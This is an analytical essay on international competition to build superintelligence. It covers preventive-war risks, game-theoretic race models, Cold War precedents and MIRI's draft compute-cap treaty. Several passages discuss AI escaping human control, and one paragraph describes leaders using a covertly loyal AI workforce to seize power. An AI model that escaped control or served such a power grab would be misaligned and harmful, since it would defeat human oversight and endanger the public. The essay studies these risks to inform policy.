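Rivals might also go to war without trying smaller steps first. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine when a state might attack to keep a rival from gaining the benefits of AGI. According to the newsletter Import AI, their answer depends on whether people believe in powerful AI. Persuading governments to take superintelligence seriously could therefore make leaders more careful with it, but it could also convince them that stopping a rival's project is worth a war.

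Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a country would go to war to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Many policymakers dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But states have started wars before because they feared that a rival was about to become much stronger, and the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if one country could see that its rival's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly.

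Karl Mueller, who contributed to the same collection as Fearon, points out that leaders act on what they believe. Even if Fearon is right that no AI can disarm a nuclear power, China might still attack because it believes that American AI will soon do so.

Another contributor, Sarah Kreps, thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because each side has to guess what the other can do. She argues that a faster and more open race might therefore be more stable. Her argument counts against a leader slowing down in secret, which would prolong the guessing, but much less against an agreed slowdown in which each side can see what the other is doing. The editors note that competition may make openness less likely, in which case a faster race would bring its dangers without the clarity Kreps hopes for.

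Taiwan is an obvious place for a conflict to begin, because China claims the island and American AI depends on chips made there. Bauschard cites a March 2025 warning from FP Analytics that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it believed that American companies were close to AGI. Even if the United States sees a large lead as a margin of safety, China could see it as the last chance to prevent American domination.

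A blockade or invasion of Taiwan could cut American companies off from most of their new chips. China would suffer too, but export controls already deny it many of the best chips made there, so it would have less to lose. An attack would be a slow way to stop superintelligence because American companies could keep using the chips they already have. It would make little sense if China expected an American superintelligence within six months, but more sense if it expected one in five years. Stricter export controls might therefore make war more attractive to China long before superintelligence arrived, although many other things would influence its decision.

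The danger extends beyond China. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' AI or stealing their best models.

### Who would control the winner?

If the leader avoids all this, aligns its AI and gains a decisive advantage, the world would depend on whoever controlled that AI. An aligned AI would carry out its developers' intentions even if those were bad for everyone else.

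Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who could stop them if enough refused to obey. AI could remove this protection. Fearon cites a paper by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on how heads of state, military officers or the leaders of AI companies might use AI to seize power. Such people could build an AI workforce loyal to one person, perhaps in a way that is hard for others to detect, and put it in charge of robots and drones. Fearon concludes that if AI really could give its owner godlike powers, racing for them would make little sense, because no safeguards would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government.

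Aschenbrenner and others who want America to win answer that someone will get this power, and that a democracy is more likely than a dictatorship to use it well. Wildeford and Delaney also consider it a drawback of MAIM that it would preserve the present balance of power and give up the chance to make the world more liberal and democratic. This is a fair argument for preferring an American lead to a Chinese one. But courts and elections restrain a president only while the people with weapons obey the law. If AI systems that obeyed only the president controlled the weapons instead, the difference between a democracy and a dictatorship could disappear.

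A winner with a greater advantage could better prevent others from building unsafe AI, but others could do less if it abused its power. Dividing control among several countries could reduce that risk.

### An entente of democracies

Amodei proposed something like this in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wanted a coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente", to develop powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the offer than to keep competing with a stronger opponent.

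Amodei also argued, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that automated AI research might turn even a temporary lead into a lasting one.

That October, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who heads the Future of Life Institute, attacked the idea in *The Hopium Wars*, calling it a suicide race. The winner of an ordinary arms race is better off than the loser, but if nobody can control superintelligence, everyone loses no matter who builds it. Tegmark believed that developers were much closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He wanted the United States and China each to impose safety standards on their own companies, since neither government would want to lose control to a machine. Both countries could still develop AI tools for uses such as medicine.

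Tegmark's criticism is hard to answer if the coalition develops AI at full speed throughout, but it applies less to Amodei's 2026 plan for pacing the frontier. Amodei still considered a Chinese lead a grave danger, because it might let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-controlled drones. Bauschard objects that Amodei expects AI to escape human control when he writes about safety, but assumes it will obey its owners when he writes about China. Amodei could consistently believe both, since an army might use obedient AI for years before losing control of a more capable system, though a military lead is worth less the sooner control becomes difficult.

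Tegmark's plan depends on each government taking the danger seriously enough to restrain its own companies without being sure that the other will do the same. The success of Amodei's plan depends on what China does while the coalition is still gaining strength. He expects China to accept a share of the benefits once it can no longer win, but China would have more reason to resist earlier, while it could still win. The coalition's promise to share might not reassure China either, because nobody could enforce it once the coalition had a decisive advantage.

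## Why states race, and what racing does to safety

Racing means developing AI as fast as possible, and less carefully than one otherwise would, for fear that a rival will build superintelligence first. A government may race even if it believes superintelligence is dangerous. Tegmark hopes the United States and China will each restrain their own companies. Whether they will do so depends largely on what either could gain by racing while the other held back.

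### Prisoner's dilemmas and trust dilemmas

Game theorists analyse such choices by asking what each side would get from every combination of decisions. Suppose that states A and B can each hold back or race. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff, the second is B's, and higher numbers are better. Here the two states face a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
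|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 12 by racing and only 10 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. A should therefore race whatever it expects B to do, and B should do the same. Both then get 1, although both would have got 10 if they had held back. Trust does not help, because each state would gain by breaking a promise to hold back even if it were certain the other would keep it.

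The states face a trust dilemma instead if racing against a restrained rival is worth only 2:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by doing whatever B does. Mutual restraint is stable once each state trusts the other, because neither can gain by changing its choice alone. A mutual race is stable for the same reason (both are Nash equilibria), so two states that would both rather hold back may still race if each fears the other will.

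*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the common argument that stopping is pointless because someone else will build the technology anyway. In that argument, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race is a trust dilemma. The second table uses the paper's payoffs but swaps the 0 and the 2, because the published order does not fit the paper's description of the game.

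Katzke and Futerman argue that the more a state believes superintelligence would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, the more it should fear a race to build it. In their view, racing makes sense only if the winner would gain such an advantage. But an AI that could defeat a superpower could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control. The AI's capabilities would also have to grow very suddenly, since rivals could otherwise keep up, and control is likely to be hardest when growth is sudden.

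How much trust a state needs depends on the payoffs. Let q be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is worth 10q to A, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better if q is more than 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

The figure is low because the table treats holding back while the other side races as only slightly worse than a mutual race. Yet Katzke and Futerman also assume that a state considers being at an adversary's mercy one of the worst things that could happen to it. If that outcome were worth −20 instead of 0, A would have to be 72% sure that B would hold back before doing so itself.

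They give an example of a government choosing to build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers China building one just as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. Building the system then looks like the smaller risk. An agreement that reduced the 20% to less than 10% would reverse the choice, even if nobody in Washington changed their mind about how dangerous superintelligence is.

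### How much safety competitors give up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article) models a race in which each competitor chooses its own level of safety. The model can therefore show how far competitors will cut their precautions, which a payoff table with two choices cannot.

In one model of an AI race, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers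 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number μ determines how much capability matters compared with taking risks. If μ is large, the most capable team usually wins, and the others gain little by skipping precautions. If μ is close to 0, the most reckless team wins.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and that all choose the same safety level. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the benefit is ε × s × e/μ. The cost is the extra chance of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the benefit equals the cost, which gives

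s = μ/(e × n),

or complete safety if this is more than 1. More competitors and more enmity both reduce safety, and a greater role for capability increases it.

Knowledge of capabilities often increases the danger. For μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
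| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability will take risks if it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its margin over the runner-up, Δ, and on the enmity between the teams, e. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, because the runner-up could then win only by cutting its own safety so far that winning would be no better for it than losing. Against a bitter enemy (e = 1), a leader with a margin of 0.3 accepts a 70% chance of disaster, while a leader with a margin of 1 can be completely safe. Two teams with nearly equal capability will both cut safety almost to nothing.

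Reducing enmity lowers the risk. In the two-team race, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 33% to 19% when teams know only their own capability, and from 42% to 23% when they know everyone's. The other results have exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because only weak teams skimp on safety and the strongest of many teams is seldom weak.

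In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager apply a similar trade-off to states racing to adopt a dangerous military technology. They find that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory. They also find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but have more reason to cut corners when they discover they are close. Better intelligence about China could therefore lead the United States to race less or more, depending on how close the two turn out to be.

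In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, every team must take part, and no team considers a disaster worse than the success of its most hated rival. These assumptions exclude a government that would rather lose to China than risk human extinction, but later models allow for one.

### When restraint pays

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derive a condition that separates the two dilemmas. In their model, two countries each develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated speed. The country that develops it first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which represents dangers such as loss of control, new weapons and war. Countries that choose the same speed are equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the slower country's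 chance of winning falls from 0.5 to x.

The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, the gain is 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2. If the harm from the shared danger is less than 2, both countries accelerate. If the harm is greater, they are in a trust dilemma, and each would hold back if it expected the other to.

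In this model, if one country is reckless, both face the full danger, even when the careful country finishes first. Once either accelerates, the other loses no safety by accelerating too. The model therefore assumes that restraint by one country alone cannot reduce the danger.

Abraham and colleagues also study a race with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any of them. The two countries can then hold back even if a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that careful development earns enough in the meantime. Let g be the gain from accelerating alone, minus the cost c, and let p be the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Careful development then has to earn more per round than accelerating alone, by at least

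g × (1 − p)/p.

If g is 1 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, the difference must be at least 0.11. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be at least 1. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. The condition is hard to meet even when AGI is far off, because a country that accelerates alone might well earn more than a careful one, through better products or a larger market share. Threatening to race forever if the other side cheats can also support cooperation, but only if each country can detect cheating.

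Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. All of these results depend on how dangerous governments believe the technology is. Without an estimate of that belief, we cannot use the models to determine which dilemma the United States and China face.

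### Four outcomes for a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a moratorium on superintelligence directly in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Their model allows for a leader and a laggard, and for a catastrophe much worse than defeat.

Each of two states either pauses or races. The model has five variables:

- Δ is the leader's lead in capability.
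- W is the winner's advantage. If W = 1, the loser of a safe race gets nothing, and if W = 0, it benefits as much as the winner.
- C is the cost of losing control, measured against a safe win, which is worth 1.
- σ is the amount of uncertainty about who will win. If it is close to 0, the slightest lead decides the race.
- s is the safety level. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

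The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Racing against a state that pauses has the same effect as an extra lead of 0.15. A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + P(lose) × [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C],

where s₁ is its own safety level and s₂ is its rival's. A state that wins gets 1 if its superintelligence is safe and loses C if it is not. A state that loses gets 1 − W if its rival's superintelligence is safe and also loses C if it is not.

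Roussel and colleagues describe four worlds that the states can end up in, depending on the numbers. In Safe Harmony, both pause because they fear a catastrophe too much to race. In Preemption, both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. In Trust, both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

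A state will join a rival's pause if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1,

and it will pause even while its rival races if

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1.

Here s is the safety level of a racing state, B is (1 − s)/σ, and L is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. The state more likely to lose must fear catastrophe more before it will pause.

For two bitter rivals (W = 1) in a race with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), with s still at 0.85, B is 1.5 and the thresholds are about 5.18L − 1 and 19.73L − 1. At parity, L is 0.5 for both states. If one state has a lead of 0.2, L is 0.12 for the leader and 0.88 for the laggard.

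| State | Joins a pause if C is at least | Pauses alone if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Either state, at parity | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Leader, 0.2 ahead | 0 | 1.35 |
| Laggard, 0.2 behind | 3.56 | 16.4 |

Suppose both governments think losing control would be three times as bad as a safe win would be good. At parity, they are in a trust dilemma. Each gets a payoff of 0.50 if both pause, and only 0.33 if it races while its rival pauses. But a state that pauses while its rival races gets −0.19, which is worse than the −0.03 it gets if both race.

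With a lead of 0.2, the leader now pauses whatever the laggard does. If the laggard races while the leader pauses, its chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. Its expected payoff rises only from 0.12 to 0.15, but that is enough to make it race. The chance of catastrophe is then about 6%, compared with 15% if both race and zero if both pause.

The leader might be able to remove the laggard's temptation, because it is small. If the loser of a safe race received about an eighth of the winner's benefit instead of nothing, the laggard would pause as well. It would also pause if both sides were more afraid of losing control. At any C above 3.56, a leader that is 0.2 ahead pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard prefers to join it, so the states no longer have to trust each other. The same lead can therefore prevent a mutual pause or secure one, depending on how much both sides fear losing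 control.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, gives a more hopeful picture of laggards. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. This fits the effect of W in Roussel and colleagues' model, where a laggard with less to lose from defeat is more willing to pause.

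Uncertainty about who will win also encourages restraint, because racing gives a state less of an advantage. If σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the thresholds at parity fall from 1.59 to 0.76 for joining a pause and from 8.86 to 2.16 for pausing alone. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly found that races are more dangerous when a small lead matters a lot.

Making races more dangerous has mixed effects on whether states pause. If a racing state had a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 15%, states at parity would join a pause at a threshold of 0.58, but would pause alone only at a threshold of about 21. This is because the model links danger to speed, so a rival that takes twice the risk also gains twice the advantage from racing.

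### What the models omit

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses can still win the race. If both states pause, one of them always builds superintelligence, and it is always safe. "Pause" therefore means being as careful as possible rather than stopping, and the researchers assume that enough care will solve alignment.

In a real halt, neither state would win the prize, and a state that secretly broke the agreement would have no competition. On a scale where domination by the rival is worth 0 and a safe win is worth 1, a racing state that was certain to win would have an expected payoff of 0.85 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.40 at C = 3. Each state would therefore keep to the halt only if it valued the present balance of power at more than 0.40. China, as the weaker power, may value that balance less than the United States does.

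The model also makes the simplifying assumption, as Abraham and colleagues do, that both states share one estimate of the danger. Suppose instead that two evenly matched rivals disagree, and that one puts C at 5 and the other at 1. The unworried government races, since 1 is below the threshold of 1.59. The worried one would have joined a pause, but it will not pause alone, since 5 is below 8.86. One unconvinced government is therefore enough to make both race.

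Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried about AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks, and the safety institutes governments founded afterwards. But polls measure what the public fears, and a government can fund an institute without giving up anything important. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order that developers share safety test results with the government, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

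Real states are not single decision-makers. A president who faces an election in two years may prefer a quick success to a safer result ten years later, and companies have their own reasons to race. The model of Roussel and colleagues ends when the first superintelligence appears, although the loser might still build an unsafe one. States in the model choose only once, between extremes, whereas real governments can slow down a little, watch how a rival responds and then decide again.

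### Racing against a rival who is far behind

The models assume that each state knows at least whether its rival is racing. In two of the best-known arms races of the twentieth century, the United States was badly wrong about this.

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission less than a year earlier and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. But in 1942, the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and it handed the research to a civilian council. German scientists continued on a small scale and never built a working reactor. The United States greatly expanded its own project in 1942, eventually spending about $2 billion on it.

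In November 1944, Allied investigators learned from documents captured in Strasbourg how far behind Germany's atomic bomb project was. The American project did not slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that Germany had given up on the bomb, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then the project had other purposes, such as defeating Japan, and nobody in charge wanted to stop so close to success.

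Despite the race to build an atomic bomb, some of the scientists worried in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, who later said that even Nazi rule would be better than the risk of "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The physicists calculated that the atmosphere would not burn, and went ahead. AI developers who share Compton's view cannot make a comparable calculation, because no established theory predicts what a more capable model will do.

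The "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in missiles, was an even clearer mistake, because the United States was ahead. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. US intelligence soon estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting about how many missiles his factories made. John F. Kennedy promised to close the gap when he ran for president in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had persuaded US intelligence that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 launchers.

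The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The American build-up also made the Soviet Union race in earnest. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for the Soviet Union's weaker arsenal, and by the end of the decade the Soviet Union had about as many intercontinental missiles as the United States.

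In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a race is safer when rivals don't know each other's capabilities, but in these two cases ignorance made the United States race harder, because officials assumed the worst about what they could not see. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states compete less once they know they are far apart in capability. That should have applied here, but in both cases the government learned the truth only after it had committed money, factories and reputations to winning.

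These two cases show that a country can start a race by itself, and that discovering the rival's weakness may not be enough to end it. They cannot show how often governments overestimate their rivals. American intelligence underestimated the Soviet Union, which tested its first atomic bomb years earlier than expected. China is also a much closer competitor in AI than Germany was in nuclear weapons, although people disagree about whether it is racing towards superintelligence at all.

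### Three risks and a reply

Rendall and colleagues argue that a country that races to superintelligence runs a great risk of losing the race, of starting a war and of losing control of its AI.

At most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and the country that starts it may lose. War becomes more likely because each side fears a sudden shift in power, and because states in a hurry may let AI help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Earlier arms races also carried the risks of losing and of war. The risk of losing control of AI is new, and Rendall and colleagues think it could be far worse than the others. Racing increases this risk by leaving less time for alignment, drawing money and researchers away from safety, and discouraging rivals from working on safety together. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the dangers.

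These risks compound. A country with a 70% chance of finishing first, a 90% chance of avoiding war and an 85% chance of keeping control would have only about a 54% chance of achieving all three.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote.

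The best reply to the three-risks argument is that restraint by the more careful side makes the less careful side more likely to win. Suppose two states are equally likely to win a race. The careful one would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it won, and the careless one a 30% chance, so the total risk is 20%. If the careful state then takes every possible precaution, its own AI becomes perfectly safe, but its chance of winning falls to 20%. The careless state now has an 80% chance of winning, which raises the total risk to 24%. With these odds of winning, restraint reduces the total risk only if the careless state is less than 1⅔ times as dangerous as the careful one was before it took precautions.

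Rendall and colleagues accept part of this. They warn that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But they doubt that an American victory would put the most careful side in charge. In their view, the Trump administration wants to dominate AI and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

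Washington and Beijing can each argue that it is the more careful side. If both believe this, both will race, and racing will make both less careful. An American official who compares the two countries' present safety standards may therefore be making the wrong comparison, because what matters is how careful each country would be after several years of racing.

The reply is a stronger argument against dropping out of a race than against slowing down while ahead. If the careful state in the example could take full precautions and still win 40% of the time, the total risk would fall from 20% to 18%. Whether it could still win that often depends on how large its lead is and how much of that lead the precautions would use up.

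Careful states can also reduce the danger without slowing down. Rendall and colleagues recommend that they share their safety research, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If shared research halved the careless state's risk in the example from 30% to 15%, the total risk would fall from 20% to 12.5%, even if both states kept racing. However, some alignment methods also make AI more useful, so sharing them could help a rival catch up, whereas permissive action links did not make the Soviet arsenal more powerful. A rival in a hurry might also ignore methods that slowed it down.

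## What an agreed slowdown would consist of

Two governments that would both prefer to slow down must still agree on how to do it. They could limit the compute used to train a model, the research that makes training more efficient, or the use of AI to do that research. They could also build advanced AI together, so that neither has to race the other. Proposals range from a halt of several decades to a plan under which AI might advance faster than it does today.

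### MIRI's draft agreement

An early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons and proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft with fifteen articles. Its main limits apply to training:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
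| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden |

The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is below what developers already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that limit to train. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit compute and leave a margin for error. They note that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below existing levels, and that the United States and other powers scrapped dozens of warships to meet them.

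A developer doing a training run between the two thresholds would have to show inspectors its code and data, get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and use only techniques on an approved list.

The draft would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, to keep it in a declared facility under constant monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. Factories could keep making chips, but the parties could cap yearly production to prevent any country from building up a stock and then leaving the agreement.

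People could keep using the models they already have. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling, and anyone could download many of them, so no government could take them back. Scher and colleagues thought continued use acceptable because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to help much with building superintelligence. That is less clear now, because IFP reports that Anthropic's models significantly outperform humans given the same time at a task that involves speeding up AI training. A treaty signed today might therefore have to restrict how people use existing models as well.

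An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. A technical body would run inspections and adjust the limits, but either country could veto its decisions. Taiwan's chip factories would need inspecting too, but China might object if Taiwan signed as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections without signing, as it already does under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

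### Why a compute cap erodes

A fixed cap on compute permits more capable models every year if researchers keep finding better ways to train them. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues assume, the cap loosens 243-fold in five years. Governments could lower the cap each year to compensate, but they would also have to shrink the number of chips that people may own without monitoring:

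| Years after signing | Today's equivalent of a 10²⁴ FLOP run | Cap that would hold capability steady | Unmonitored H100s allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0.07 |

After a little more than two and a half years, a single H100 would exceed the limit. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is feasible and think it shouldn't be done.

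The cap would erode much faster if methods improved at the rate IFP considers possible, at least tenfold a year. After five years of tenfold improvement, developers could do within the cap what once took 100,000 times as much compute. But both rates describe a period when companies could test new methods in ever larger experiments, so methods would probably improve more slowly under a cap.

Strict designs restrict research for this reason. If a ban cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 20%, the cap would take about 30 years to weaken as much as it otherwise would in five. A research ban might also stop someone from developing an entirely different kind of AI that needs too few chips for a compute cap to apply.

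### What a research ban would cost

The draft would restrict four kinds of research: better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. A division of the technical body would decide which projects to forbid and which to allow under supervision. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching forbidden research.

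These rules would directly affect a fairly small group. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work. Governments would interview such researchers, track where they worked and punish those who broke the rules. But many of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences would also have to check whether their own projects were legal.

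The closest American precedent for restricting AI research is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about building nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. AI research would be harder to restrict, because thousands of people already know the methods and the same idea can have both harmless and dangerous uses. A technique that helps a program learn from fewer medical scans might also help a general model learn from less text.

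To preserve useful work, the draft allows research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and self-driving cars, and the technical body could let some of these projects exceed the training ceiling. But general models would improve little or not at all, and the world would lose any benefits that better ones could have brought to medicine and economic growth. If Bostrom is right that superintelligence could prevent most deaths, this loss is by far the largest drawback of a long halt.

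### States that stay out

An agreement between only the United States and China would not last long. Scher and colleagues expect a developer in another country to catch up with the present frontier in a couple of years. To give other states a strong reason to join, their draft would let only members buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. Outsiders might still rent computing power in member countries, under the same monitoring as everyone else.

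If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A member that attacked would have to state its purpose publicly, stop once the danger had passed and not annex territory. Other members would agree not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions.

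A member could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such rules can fail. North Korea left the NPT and accepted sanctions to get nuclear weapons. They cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for using force, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Attacking a nuclear-armed state that stayed out of the agreement would be far more dangerous.

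In "The Coalition", MIRI compares the agreement to a wartime alliance. Britain and the Soviet Union fought Germany together despite their hostility to each other, and China's communists and nationalists interrupted a civil war to resist Japan. Members of such an alliance try to defeat their enemy, not just deter it. MIRI thinks that deterrence would fail against people convinced they can build superintelligence and profit from it, and that members must therefore make it impossible for anyone to build it unsafely.

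Nonproliferation treaties are an imperfect model because they try to keep dangerous technology out of the wrong hands, whereas this agreement would stop everyone, including the superpowers, from creating it. A nonproliferation treaty can also be useful even if some countries acquire the weapons, as India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea did despite the NPT, but a single unsafe superintelligence could be enough to cause a global catastrophe. MIRI also intends the halt to be temporary, like a wartime alliance.

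The comparison with wartime alliances has weaknesses. The Allies could see German armies advancing, while governments still disagree about whether superintelligence is a threat. MIRI concedes this and hopes the danger will become clear in time. Wartime alliances also rarely have to last for decades. China's communists and nationalists were fighting each other again soon after Japan surrendered.

One reader of MIRI's essay suggests that the two powers would have a reason to join a slowdown even if they did not fear losing control of AI. An obedient AI would still be terrifying in an enemy's hands, so they could at least cooperate to keep it from everyone else.

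### Ending the halt

The draft has no end date. Before ending the halt, Scher and colleagues would want evidence that alignment methods work, good controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models, and a cautious development project under international monitoring. World leaders might also want social problems such as mass unemployment solved first. It would be hard to tell when such problems had been solved, so a government that wanted to prolong the halt could always find a reason.

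Under the draft's voting rules, raising the limits requires the consent of both the United States and China, so either could keep the halt in force alone for as long as the other obeyed it. The parties could instead make the limits expire unless both governments renewed them. That would prevent an accidental permanent ban, but either government could then end the halt by declining to renew the limits, even if alignment remained unsolved.

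*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that how an agreement should end depends on how it is enforced. If violators face only sanctions, a country can leave early and accept the punishment. In a stricter arrangement, the parties would hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them could stop development by withholding its key. This would make cheating much harder, but the parties would have to agree on when to give up the keys.

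### Slow development instead of a halt

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* proposes a deal that would ban runaway acceleration but let development continue. Axios reports that the deal is meant to include all the major powers, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory regime with China the linchpin of the plan.

Few people would experience the plan as the temporary pause in frontier research that Semafor describes. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that in the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The plan therefore gives up much less than a halt would, but governments would have to manage enormous social change while also trying to solve alignment.

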